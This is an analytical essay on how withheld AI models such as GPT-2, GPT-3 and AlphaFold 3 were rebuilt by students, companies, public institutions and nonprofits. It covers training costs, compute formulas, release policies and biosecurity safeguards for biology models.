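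OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported. The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. This was only weakly reassuring about the full model, because few people had been able to use it before its release. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know of every threat.

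### The student copies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich, was among the first to rebuild the full-size GPT-2. He did most of the work in April and May 2019. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and had never used this type of model before. He used the money to prepare the dataset and run tests. For the training itself, Google lent him a large cluster of its own AI chips through a programme for researchers, which he believed was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. The training took around a week, with interruptions.

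He had to guess at whatever OpenAI had left out of its paper, including how the company had changed the size of the training steps over time and how it had joined separate documents into one stream of text. His chips had too little memory for the standard training algorithm, so he used another one.

Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but then changed his mind. In the *Addendum* to his announcement, he wrote that his copy would not have had the impact of the original, but that others might use it as a shortcut to a better model. He also thought that publishing it would undermine his message.

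Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University did publish theirs. *OpenGPT-2* put the value of the cloud computing at about $50,000, and Google again supplied it for free. The team started from the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings. For training text, they followed OpenAI's published method and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned those pages, so the Brown team chose its own filters, such as dropping very short documents. The team also tried to get details from OpenAI, without success.

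They reported "similar perplexities over most datasets" to the original. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The result is good evidence that the two models predicted text about equally well, but less direct evidence about OpenAI's worry, which was whether people would believe what the model wrote.

The Brown team concluded that delaying a release protects people only if the model is hard to rebuild. They reasoned that since two master's students with no experience in language modelling had just rebuilt this one, an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same. They added that large language models were the best tools for recognising machine-written text, so withholding them made such text harder to detect.

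The argument is convincing about skill but less so about compute, because both student projects depended on hardware lent by Google. If the run was worth $50,000 and Leahy could spend about a sixtieth of that, the lag formula with r = 4 gives a wait of three years without that loan. Google presumably would not have lent the same machine to a spammer. But a government that runs disinformation campaigns could easily afford $50,000, and such governments were among OpenAI's worries. Withholding GPT-2 could at best have delayed poorer misusers, and only until the Brown copy was public, when they could use it instead of spending $50,000 to train their own.

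The point about detection is partly right. In May, OpenAI had published hundreds of thousands of samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, and researchers could train detectors on those without the weights. But an attacker who trains the model further makes its output harder to detect, and only people with the weights can study that. OpenAI gave help with detection as one reason for releasing the full model.

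### Staging as a test of publication practice

By November, withholding the full GPT-2 model could hardly keep the capability out of circulation, because the Brown copy had been public for over two months and other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence, they will need many historical examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that somebody has to create those examples where none exist. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that releasing the model in stages had achieved little because it was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Cohen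 told the magazine that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

Other developers followed OpenAI's example, at least for a while. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size copy. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops language software, and the team behind Grover held back their largest models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model out of respect for OpenAI's release schedule, although it did not think the risks justified such a schedule. This restraint could last only as long as everyone able to build the model agreed with it. The Brown team disagreed and published its copy within days of OpenAI's August update.

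*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend staged release, and describes a case where it went wrong. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

By June 2024, anyone could train a "GPT-2 class" model for around $20, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*. Given the price, he more likely meant the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a twelfth of the full model's weights. In that case, the training cost for a given model size had fallen roughly threefold a year since the Brown project, assuming the same amount of training text. If he meant the full-size model, the cost had fallen about fivefold a year.

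### GPT-3 as a service

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples in the request. This time OpenAI did not start by releasing smaller versions, and it gave no schedule for releasing the large one. Customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service.

The GPT-3 paper explained how the model worked and gave most of its training settings. Ben Cottier, who made detailed case studies of GPT-3 and its successors in 2022, found that nearly all developers of such models still published this kind of information. He thought they did so to make their results credible and attract good researchers. By his estimate, knowing GPT-3's settings reduced the compute needed to copy it by about 8%. The main obstacle to copying the model was the cost of the training run.

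Cottier identified twelve other models, developed by September 2022, that were roughly comparable to GPT-3. The earliest was DeepMind's Gopher, which finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and was probably better. DeepMind had a head start because it had begun work on large language models before GPT-3 appeared, but Geoffrey Irving, one of the Gopher researchers, told Cottier that GPT-3 gave the organisation further motivation.

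Google took an estimated 18 months from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 to surpass it with its PaLM model, eleven months longer than DeepMind took. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google had the resources to build such a model even before OpenAI did, but that building one may not have been a priority.

By the end of 2021, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs, Baidu and others had their own large models, but none of them let outsiders download the weights. Several of these firms could have ended OpenAI's control over this class of model long before anyone did, but they had the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to keep their models private, and some also worried about misuse.

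### What a copy of GPT-3 cost

Meta made the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 on purpose, with a model called OPT-175B. Cottier estimated what each project needed.

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
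| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The ranges are his 90% intervals. Another common estimate for GPT-3's final run, $4.6 million, is just below his range. By his central estimates, Meta's final run cost one-seventh as much as OpenAI's, mainly because Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can do this work up to six times as efficiently as the V100s OpenAI used. Average hardware gains of 30 to 49% a year would only have cut the cost roughly in half, so a follower that waits for a new generation of chips can gain more than it would at the average rate.

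Cottier also worked out how far money can replace skill. In slightly rearranged form, his model is

Q = B × U ÷ (K × D × P)

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and B is the compute budget. U is utilisation, and K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run. P is the list price of an operation on a rented chip at full speed, and D is the fraction of that price the team pays. A skilled team keeps its chips busy and wastes little compute on failed experiments, so it has a high U and a low K. At 2022 prices, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations would have cost about $820,000 with perfect utilisation, no experiments and no discount.

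| Budget | Utilisation | Share of compute left for the final run | Price paid, relative to list price | Who could manage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | one half | 30% | leading labs |
| $3 million | 40% | one quarter | 35% | a start-up with four experienced engineers |
| $10 million | 30% | one fifth | 63% | four people with two years' experience between them |

He was 70% confident that these figures were right to within a factor of two. An inexperienced group could make up for its mistakes with a larger budget, but such groups rarely had $10 million, so they needed a sponsor.

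### EleutherAI's volunteers

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy co-founded, set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the chips. The volunteers began work on their training software in December 2020 and finished training their largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in January 2022. Two people did most of the work, and the group spent essentially none of its own money. The model had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and performed worse.

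Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Cottier guessed that having GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months (between one and six), and that a ready-made dataset would have saved another four weeks. The whole project took more than a year. Most contributors worked on it in their spare time, and the training run used about 9.3 × 10^22 operations, less than a third of what GPT-3 used.

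That might have been nearly enough compute with a better recipe. In March 2022, a month after EleutherAI published its model, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other letters are constants. Here B and D no longer have the meanings they had in the budget formula. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

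Cottier put GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens into this formula, which gave an error of 2.0025. He then looked for the combination that would reach the same error with the least compute. It had about 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion tokens, and needed 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third of what OpenAI had used and only slightly more than EleutherAI's run. A similar prediction error does not guarantee similar abilities, and his estimates of compute can be off by a factor of two. Still, AlexaTM, which had 20 billion weights and followed roughly this recipe, beat GPT-3 on some tests. By early 2022, a lack of text and of one research result may have limited EleutherAI more than a lack of chips did.

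### Meta and BigScience

Meta released OPT-175B, which had the same number of weights as GPT-3, about 23 months after GPT-3 came out. Cottier counted it as a successful replication. Meta had its own chips and a professional team, and he estimated that training code from OpenAI would have saved the team only about two weeks. Meta gave the full model to researchers who applied for it but did not offer it for general download.

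Hugging Face and two French public computing bodies started BigScience, a research workshop that brought together people from universities and companies. French state agencies granted it computing time worth about $3.4 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BigScience trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, for nearly four months and released it in July 2022 for anyone to download. It is less clear how close BLOOM came to GPT-3. Cottier placed it in the same class, but in November 2022 he was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was indisputably better than GPT-3.

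A third copy, GLM-130B, appeared in August 2022. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained it, and the start-up Zhipu.AI, now Z.ai, paid for the compute. The researchers reported that it beat GPT-3 on three tests by one to nine percentage points. Cottier suspected that they had picked flattering tests but thought the model was probably better than GPT-3 overall. Like Meta, the researchers asked users to apply for the weights.

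OpenAI's restrictions helped motivate some of these projects. Meta's researchers complained that limited access to large models was holding back work on bias and reliability, and BigScience said it wanted to change a situation in which a few industrial labs had exclusive rights. A company that sells access to a withheld model also shows others that the model is worth copying, and Cottier thought the excitement around OpenAI's service had considerably sped up the spread of similar models.

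### Why the second delay was longer

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Compute for the copy's training run | about $50,000 | about $1.7 million (OPT-175B) |
| First copy that outsiders could obtain | August 2019, after 6 months | May 2022, after about 23 months |
| First copy that anyone could download | August 2019, after 6 months | July 2022, after about 26 months |
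| Builders | two master's students | Meta, then BigScience |
| Source of the chips | Google | Meta, then the French state |

The copy of GPT-3 cost about 34 times as much as the copy of GPT-2 and took about four times as long to appear. This fits the lag formula, which predicts that the delay grows much more slowly than the cost. But two cases are weak evidence, and the groups that built the copies had very different budgets.

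The higher cost also changed who could rebuild a model. Google could lend a student a machine for a week without much thought, but a training run costing millions needed a company's or a government's approval. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had replicated GPT-3 on its own by September 2022. Such groups took part only when a partner supplied the compute, which gave that partner a say in whether the project happened.

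Compute alone does not explain the two-year wait for a public copy. DeepMind had a better model after seven months, but the public got one only when a group with enough chips also wanted to share its model. OpenAI's exclusive hold on the capability stopped being a business advantage over DeepMind within the year, but the barrier to misuse by the general public lasted much longer because OpenAI's competitors also kept their models private.

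The public copies did little to help the leading labs' competitors catch up. Google and DeepMind already had stronger models, and Cottier doubted that the published weights would help them develop their next ones faster. Outside researchers gained more, since they could now study a large model directly and train it further.

### Cottier's forecast

Late in 2022 Cottier predicted that, for at least five years, leading labs would continue to withhold their best models and others would respond by building and publishing equivalents. He gave a 70% chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the frontier and want to spread its models, and he named Meta as a candidate. He thought it more likely than not that this kind of copying would fall off substantially after five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead to copy or because the developers who could still keep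 up would decide that publishing had become too dangerous. He also expected, with 70% confidence, that the three leading developers would become more closed each year.

By October 2026, nearly four of the five years had passed, and the first part of the prediction had held up well. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, and Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Z.ai had released strong open-weight models in 2025 and 2026. The prediction about closedness also looks broadly right. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 fits it, although the company released the weights of some smaller models in 2025.

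The predicted decline cannot be tested before late 2027. Cottier based his prediction on the view that compute was the largest obstacle to copying and would remain so. Leaders' budgets have kept growing, which supports his view, but falling training costs count against it. He also described a decline in which developers stop publishing because they consider it too dangerous, but this requires every capable developer to reach that conclusion. In 2019, more than five groups withheld their copies of GPT-2, but the capability became public when one team disagreed.

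## AlphaFold and its open copies: when the withheld model is cheap to rebuild

Copying GPT-3 took a training run costing millions of dollars, so the public had to wait until a large company or a government paid for one. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needs far less compute. A university laboratory came fairly close to matching its second version within about seven months. When DeepMind withheld the third version in 2024, a start-up, a group at MIT and a nonprofit consortium each built its own. In early 2026 a DeepMind spin-off announced a better model, and outside scientists could not tell whether they would need the company's private data to catch up.

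### Small models and scarce data

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the shape by experiment, but this is slow. A protein-structure model predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, usually along with similar sequences from other organisms. The similar sequences help because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.

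These models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures determined by experiment. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the bank held about 213,000 entries and grew by only 6.5% between 2022 and 2023. A developer with ten times as many chips can't produce ten times as many experimental structures. Many developers add structures predicted by earlier models, but that supply is also limited.

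Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a review of 1,196 models released since September 2024, concluded that the availability and quality of data limit biological AI more than compute does. Ali Madani of Profluent, a protein-design company, gave Fortune (2025) a similar account of what makes his company's models better, although he thought developers were far from running out of data. He was talking about models that learn from protein sequences, and public databases hold billions of those, whereas experimental structures are scarce.

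Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold's training compute at about 10^20 operations, roughly 1/3,000 of GPT-3's. That figure is for the first version, which DeepMind described in 2020. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 3 × 10^21 operations for AlphaFold 2, which is thirty times as much but still only 1/100 of GPT-3's.

The figure for AlphaFold 3 is less certain. Epoch AI found that the largest specialised protein models, which include AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much compute as the largest protein language models. One of the largest protein language models, the Chinese xTrimoPGLM-100B, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train in 2023. A tenth of that, 6 × 10^22 operations or about a fifth of GPT-3's compute, is a reasonable guess at the upper end for a model like AlphaFold 3.

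These projects are small by the standards of the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10^24 operations would cost in the "high millions" of dollars. If that means $5 million to $10 million, repeating AlphaFold 2's training run would cost $15,000 to $30,000, and a run of 6 × 10^22 operations would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Failed attempts and experiments would add to both. A well-funded laboratory could afford the smaller run, and a biotech start-up could afford either.

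### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in November 2020 at CASP14, a contest in protein structure prediction held every two years. Its combined score was 2.7 times that of the next best method, according to *The AlphaFold revolution in Structural Biology*, a blog history of the field. DeepMind did not publish a full description until July 2021.

In the meantime, other researchers knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2. It went directly from a set of related sequences to a structure, used attention (the mechanism by which Transformers decide which parts of their input matter to each other), and had a final stage that handled a protein the same way however it was rotated. Researchers did not know the detailed design, exactly what DeepMind had trained the model to minimise, or the techniques that made training work.

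David Baker's lab at the University of Washington built a model called RoseTTAFold from this outline and trained it for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about half of AlphaFold 2's compute. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold had an average TM-score, a measure of how closely the overall predicted shape matches the real one, of 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Some of the difference may come from the shorter training, but Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's method was also more efficient.

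Even this run was beyond many academics. A researcher with four GPUs, the typical number in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, would have needed 64 weeks on the same type of chip. But one well-equipped laboratory was enough to end DeepMind's exclusive hold on most of the capability, and it did so without a sponsor's supercomputer or DeepMind's recipe.

The two papers came out on 15 July 2021. DeepMind also published code for running AlphaFold 2 and later put predictions for more than 200 million proteins into a free database. It did not release the training code, so a group of academics wrote their own, trained a copy called OpenFold from scratch and matched the original's accuracy.

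### The AlphaFold 3 server

DeepMind was much less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a model that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Google claimed in *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* that the model was 50% more accurate than the best traditional methods on one standard test. Such predictions are valuable to drug companies, including Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind spin-off that helped build the model.

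The AlphaFold 3 paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2024 without code or weights. Scientists could send requests to a free web server, but only for non-commercial work. The server at first allowed ten predictions a day, according to the GGR Newsletter. It accepted only certain small molecules, so users couldn't predict how a protein would bind to a potential new drug, which was the most profitable use of the model.

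DeepMind said it withheld the code to balance access for researchers against its business interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, an extract from *Nature*'s own news coverage. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes a broader defence from the journal's editors, who said that decisions about code depend on many factors, including biosecurity, and that *Nature* can accept alternatives such as pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the algorithms that a computer can't run.

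Many scientists were angry. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalled in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that within an hour of publication, emails were circulating that complained nobody could test or reproduce the results. She, Beltrao and eight other colleagues wrote to *Nature*. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, their letter, contrasts the new paper with AlphaFold 2, whose open code other researchers had adapted for many purposes. The signatories also argued that researchers would waste months turning the pseudocode into a working program. By 28 May more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Undark.

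DeepMind gave way quickly. Pushmeet Kohli, a co-author of the paper, promised on X that academics would be able to download the model within six months. The writer in Undark objected that the post did not commit the company to anything, but DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024, almost exactly on time. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told fellow users that they still had to apply for the weights. Google DeepMind decides on each application at its "sole discretion", usually within two or three working days, and permits only non-commercial use.

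The protest probably did more than competition to change DeepMind's mind, since Kohli made his promise while the protest was still growing and before outsiders had time to build a copy. The protest worked because DeepMind wanted the standing that comes with a paper in *Nature*, and scientists could argue that it had not earned that standing. A company that publishes only a press release does not face this pressure. DeepMind also gave up less than it seems, because it released the weights to academics but not to drug companies, which are the customers and competitors of Isomorphic Labs.

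### Three open versions

DeepMind's terms gave excluded companies a good reason to support a copy they could use commercially. IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models* lists two of the resulting models: Chai-1, which the start-up Chai Discovery released in 2024, and Boltz-2, which came from MIT in 2025. The OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit whose members include biotech and drug companies, built OpenFold3 with Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. The consortium released a preview first, then an improved version with the training data and code in March 2026.

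Tamarind Bio's *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding* finds that an early release of OpenFold3, like the other copies, matches or beats AlphaFold 3 on some tasks and trails it on others. Tamarind belongs to the consortium, but its assessment agrees fairly well with Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*, a summary of the developers' own tests. The early release was slightly worse than AlphaFold 3 on single proteins, where little room for improvement is left. It was clearly worse on drug-like molecules that bind in unfamiliar ways, and worst of all on antibodies, the immune proteins that recognise invaders.

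| Model | Builder | Release | Accuracy against AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 2024 | similar on some tasks, behind on others |
| Boltz-2 | scientists at MIT | 2025 | close overall; also predicts how strongly a drug binds |
| OpenFold3 | Columbia University and the OpenFold Consortium | preview, then full release in March 2026 | competitive on most tasks, weak on antibodies |

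All three models follow AlphaFold 3's general approach, so each probably cost about as much to train as the original, in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The OpenFold Consortium says it needs compute, new datasets and software engineering, and asks for partners to help pay for them.

The full release of OpenFold3 came 22 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, nearly as long as the public waited for a copy of GPT-3. The lag formula cannot explain this delay, because it gives no lag when a follower's budget already covers the training run (G is 1 or less). The remaining explanation is the time it takes to learn how to build the model, assemble the data and find the mistakes. Supercomputing System AI Lab's *MegaFold*, a project to speed up the training of such models, gives an idea of the work involved. It found that many of the shortcuts that make language models run efficiently fail on AlphaFold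 3's design. A group can buy more chips to make up for some of this inefficiency, but it still has to work out which detail of the method it has misunderstood.

A usable copy, Chai-1, came much sooner, within eight months of the paper. DeepMind's restrictions therefore mattered for less than a year to a company that only wanted a commercial tool, but researchers who wanted to check and retrain every part of the system waited longer.

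### A new private lead

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it does not intend to publish. Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a test of predicting how drugs fit into proteins, those least like the training data. It also claims that IsoDDE predicts how strongly a drug binds more accurately than the slow physics simulations that drug companies rely on.

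On a set of 334 difficult antibody cases, Isomorphic reports 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. These ratios suggest that AlphaFold 3, nearly two years after its publication, still produced almost nine times as many high-quality predictions as Boltz-2. Isomorphic chose the test and has an interest in the result. But OpenFold3's developers also name antibodies as their model's main weakness, so the gap is probably real, even if its reported size is unreliable.

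AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance, "on the scale of an AlphaFold4", in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. He was most impressed by its results on unfamiliar molecules and inferred that the company had found something new. But the 27-page technical report explains very little about how the system works, and scientists disagree about what explains its lead.

Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, credited a mixture of compute, data and algorithms, which leaves most explanations open. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders couldn't judge how much these had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still getting large improvements from public data.

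Corso leads a competing project and has reason to sound confident, but later models could show whether he is right. If open developers match IsoDDE using public data, its lead came from know-how, which followers recovered after both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. If they can't match it on the unfamiliar molecules, private data becomes the likelier explanation. That lead could last much longer, because competitors can't rent a drug company's unpublished experiments the way they can rent computing power.

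Compute may still account for part of the lead. Isomorphic's antibody results compare the models at increasing amounts of compute per prediction, and a company with plenty of chips can make many attempts at a valuable target. But this is an advantage in using the model rather than building it, and it wouldn't stop a smaller group from training an equivalent.

Isomorphic's lead has commercial value, whatever its source. The company has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions, and it is preparing clinical trials of its own drugs. A year or two of exclusive use may be enough for a drug company, because a patent on a molecule remains valuable after competitors have matched the software used to find it.

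### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

By contrast, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built a genome model called Evo 2 with support from Nvidia and published it for others to use. A genome model learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text, and can then assess mutations or propose new sequences.

Evo 2 has 40 billion weights, far more than the AlphaFold models, and is one of the largest models trained specifically on biology. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs in the field used about 10^24 operations, and Evo 2 was probably near that level. That is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, so a nonprofit would need a generous partner to provide it, but it is only about a hundredth of the compute used to train a frontier language model.

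Arc assessed the risks before release and removed certain viral and other pathogen sequences from the training data. The idea is that a model trained without such sequences will be of little help to someone who wants to misuse them, so its developer can release it without checking who uses it. EvolutionaryScale did the same for the version of its protein model ESM3 whose weights it published.

Leaving virus data out of a model's training makes little difference to most biologists. Viruses account for only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, and many of those are harmless to people. The omission mainly hurts virologists and vaccine developers, who get a worse tool for legitimate work. Restricting access instead would have let approved virologists use a complete model, but everyone else would have had to apply.

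Leaving abilities out of a model is a weaker safeguard than it looks when the weights are published, because others can restore those abilities with further training. A developer can prevent this by keeping the weights private, but then it is relying on access control again.

### Control without a compute gap

Compute thresholds are a poor way to control narrow models. Even the special threshold that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set for biological models was 10^23 operations, more than thirty times AlphaFold 2's training compute. A limit low enough to cover AlphaFold 2 would apply to training runs that cost about as much as a used car, and that cost falls every year.

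The number of developers also makes biology models hard to control. A handful of companies build the frontier language models, whereas universities produce the great majority of the biology models in Epoch AI's database. About one in five of those models adapts an existing one, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. A regulator can learn little about this kind of work by tracking chip sales and data centres.

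The argument is weaker for the largest biology models. Training xTrimoPGLM-100B took more than five months on 768 A100 chips, and the model beat smaller ones on most tests, so scale helps with some tasks. If the dangerous abilities need models at least that large, compute will give some control over them for a while. But Epoch AI suspects that compute matters even less for misuse than for biology in general. Growth in the compute used for the largest specialised models has also slowed, to about 2.2 times a year since 2022, with a wide margin of error.

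Developers can control access to their models, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3, but few do. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biology models. Villalobos and Atanasov had earlier found, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, that the most capable biology models tended to have more safeguards than the rest. This is somewhat reassuring, since many models pose little danger and don't need safeguards. But once Chai-1 was available, a company whose application DeepMind had rejected could get most of AlphaFold 3's abilities from Chai-1.

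Controlling data limits followers more than controlling compute does, because they need data however cheap chips become. Holders of sensitive experimental results could share them only with vetted researchers, much as drug companies already keep their structures private for commercial reasons. This can work for unpublished results, but it does little about the large public collections the field depends on, and closing those would harm far more research than it would protect.

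Other safeguards apply after a model has produced a design. A design can't make anyone ill until somebody produces it, and laboratories commonly order the DNA they need from specialist suppliers, who can check who is buying and whether the order contains anything dangerous. This screening covers designs from withheld models, open copies and models unknown to regulators, so it doesn't depend on any developer's lead. But suppliers have to take part, and those that screen carefully bear costs that careless competitors avoid, which is a reason for governments to make screening compulsory.

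## Ai2, Apertus and pooled computers: what nonprofit and public builders can train

A nonprofit consortium could rebuild AlphaFold 3 because a training run probably cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars. General language models near the frontier cost far more. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and decided in 2019 that donations would not cover the cost of building them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, still builds language models, as do Swiss public institutions and networks of people who pool their computers. Training their models has taken less than a tenth of the compute used to train a frontier model, and usually much less.

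### Why OpenAI took investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. On 11 March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, it set up a profit-making arm called OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It expected to need "billions of dollars" for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers.

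A nonprofit can accept gifts but cannot sell shares. OpenAI found no existing legal structure that suited it, so it created one it called "capped-profit". First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

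Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called this petty cash compared with what the company would need. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after most of the staff had moved to the company, according to tax filings cited in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press story published by WTOP. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about a thousand times what the nonprofit spent in 2018.

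The new structure gave OpenAI a reason to charge for its models. In 2019 it said that it was developing technology rather than products and would work out later how to earn a return. Fifteen months later it was offering GPT-3 as a paid service. Investors can't be the only reason OpenAI restricted access to its models, since it had already withheld GPT-2 before it created the company, but they made it costly to give the best ones away.

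### What Olmo 3 cost

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded Ai2 in 2014. Its main language models, the Olmo family, are fully open. The first of them depended on LUMI, a public supercomputer. *OLMo* (2024) credits a partnership with CSC, Finland's national computing centre, and the chip maker AMD for Ai2's time on the machine.

Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for the larger one. The main training phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, then 35 days on 1,024. Two short phases on selected material, such as mathematics, code and long documents, took about two and a half days. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that reasons step by step, took another nine days. The whole process took 56 days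 and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is more than three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 and around a hundredth of what a frontier model takes.

The $2.75 million pays for training with a method that already works, and developing that method cost much more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the chip time behind both sizes of Olmo 3, including experiments and failed runs, at 8.34 million GPU-hours. Final runs took 1.49 million of those hours, or 18%. At $2 an hour, the full bill would be about $17 million. Ai2 also used about 4.9 million hours on AMD chips at Frontier, an American public supercomputer, to generate artificial training data.

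Experiments took 68.5% of the compute in the main training phase and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. Each stage needs its own settings and data, and builders can find good ones only by trying them. An earlier study by some of the same researchers estimated that development took about half of the compute for a simpler process with less post-training.

Reasoning models add to the expense. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The post-training specific to the 32-billion-weight reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as the ordinary assistant's, and 87% of that energy went to generating attempts.

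Ai2's 18% falls within the range that Denain and Wu found at three companies, although it is a share of chip hours rather than dollars. Ai2 could read everything other developers had published and still used more than four-fifths of its chip time on experiments, which suggests that developers who follow others save less on exploration than one might expect. However, Ai2 is a research institute, and some of its experiments contributed more to science than to the final model.

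Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that publishing experiments spares other groups from repeating them. Ai2 used 5.6 times as much compute in total as in its final runs. A group that followed the published recipe closely might get that ratio below 2 and save most of the compute. The saving would be smaller for a group that wanted a better model than Olmo 3 rather than a similar one.

### How good it is

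Ettinger and colleagues compared an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, with other models whose weights are public, including Qwen 3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, Gemma 3 from Google, and the Swiss model Apertus.

| Test (score in %) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 | 0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 9.7 |
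| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 27.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 70.2 |
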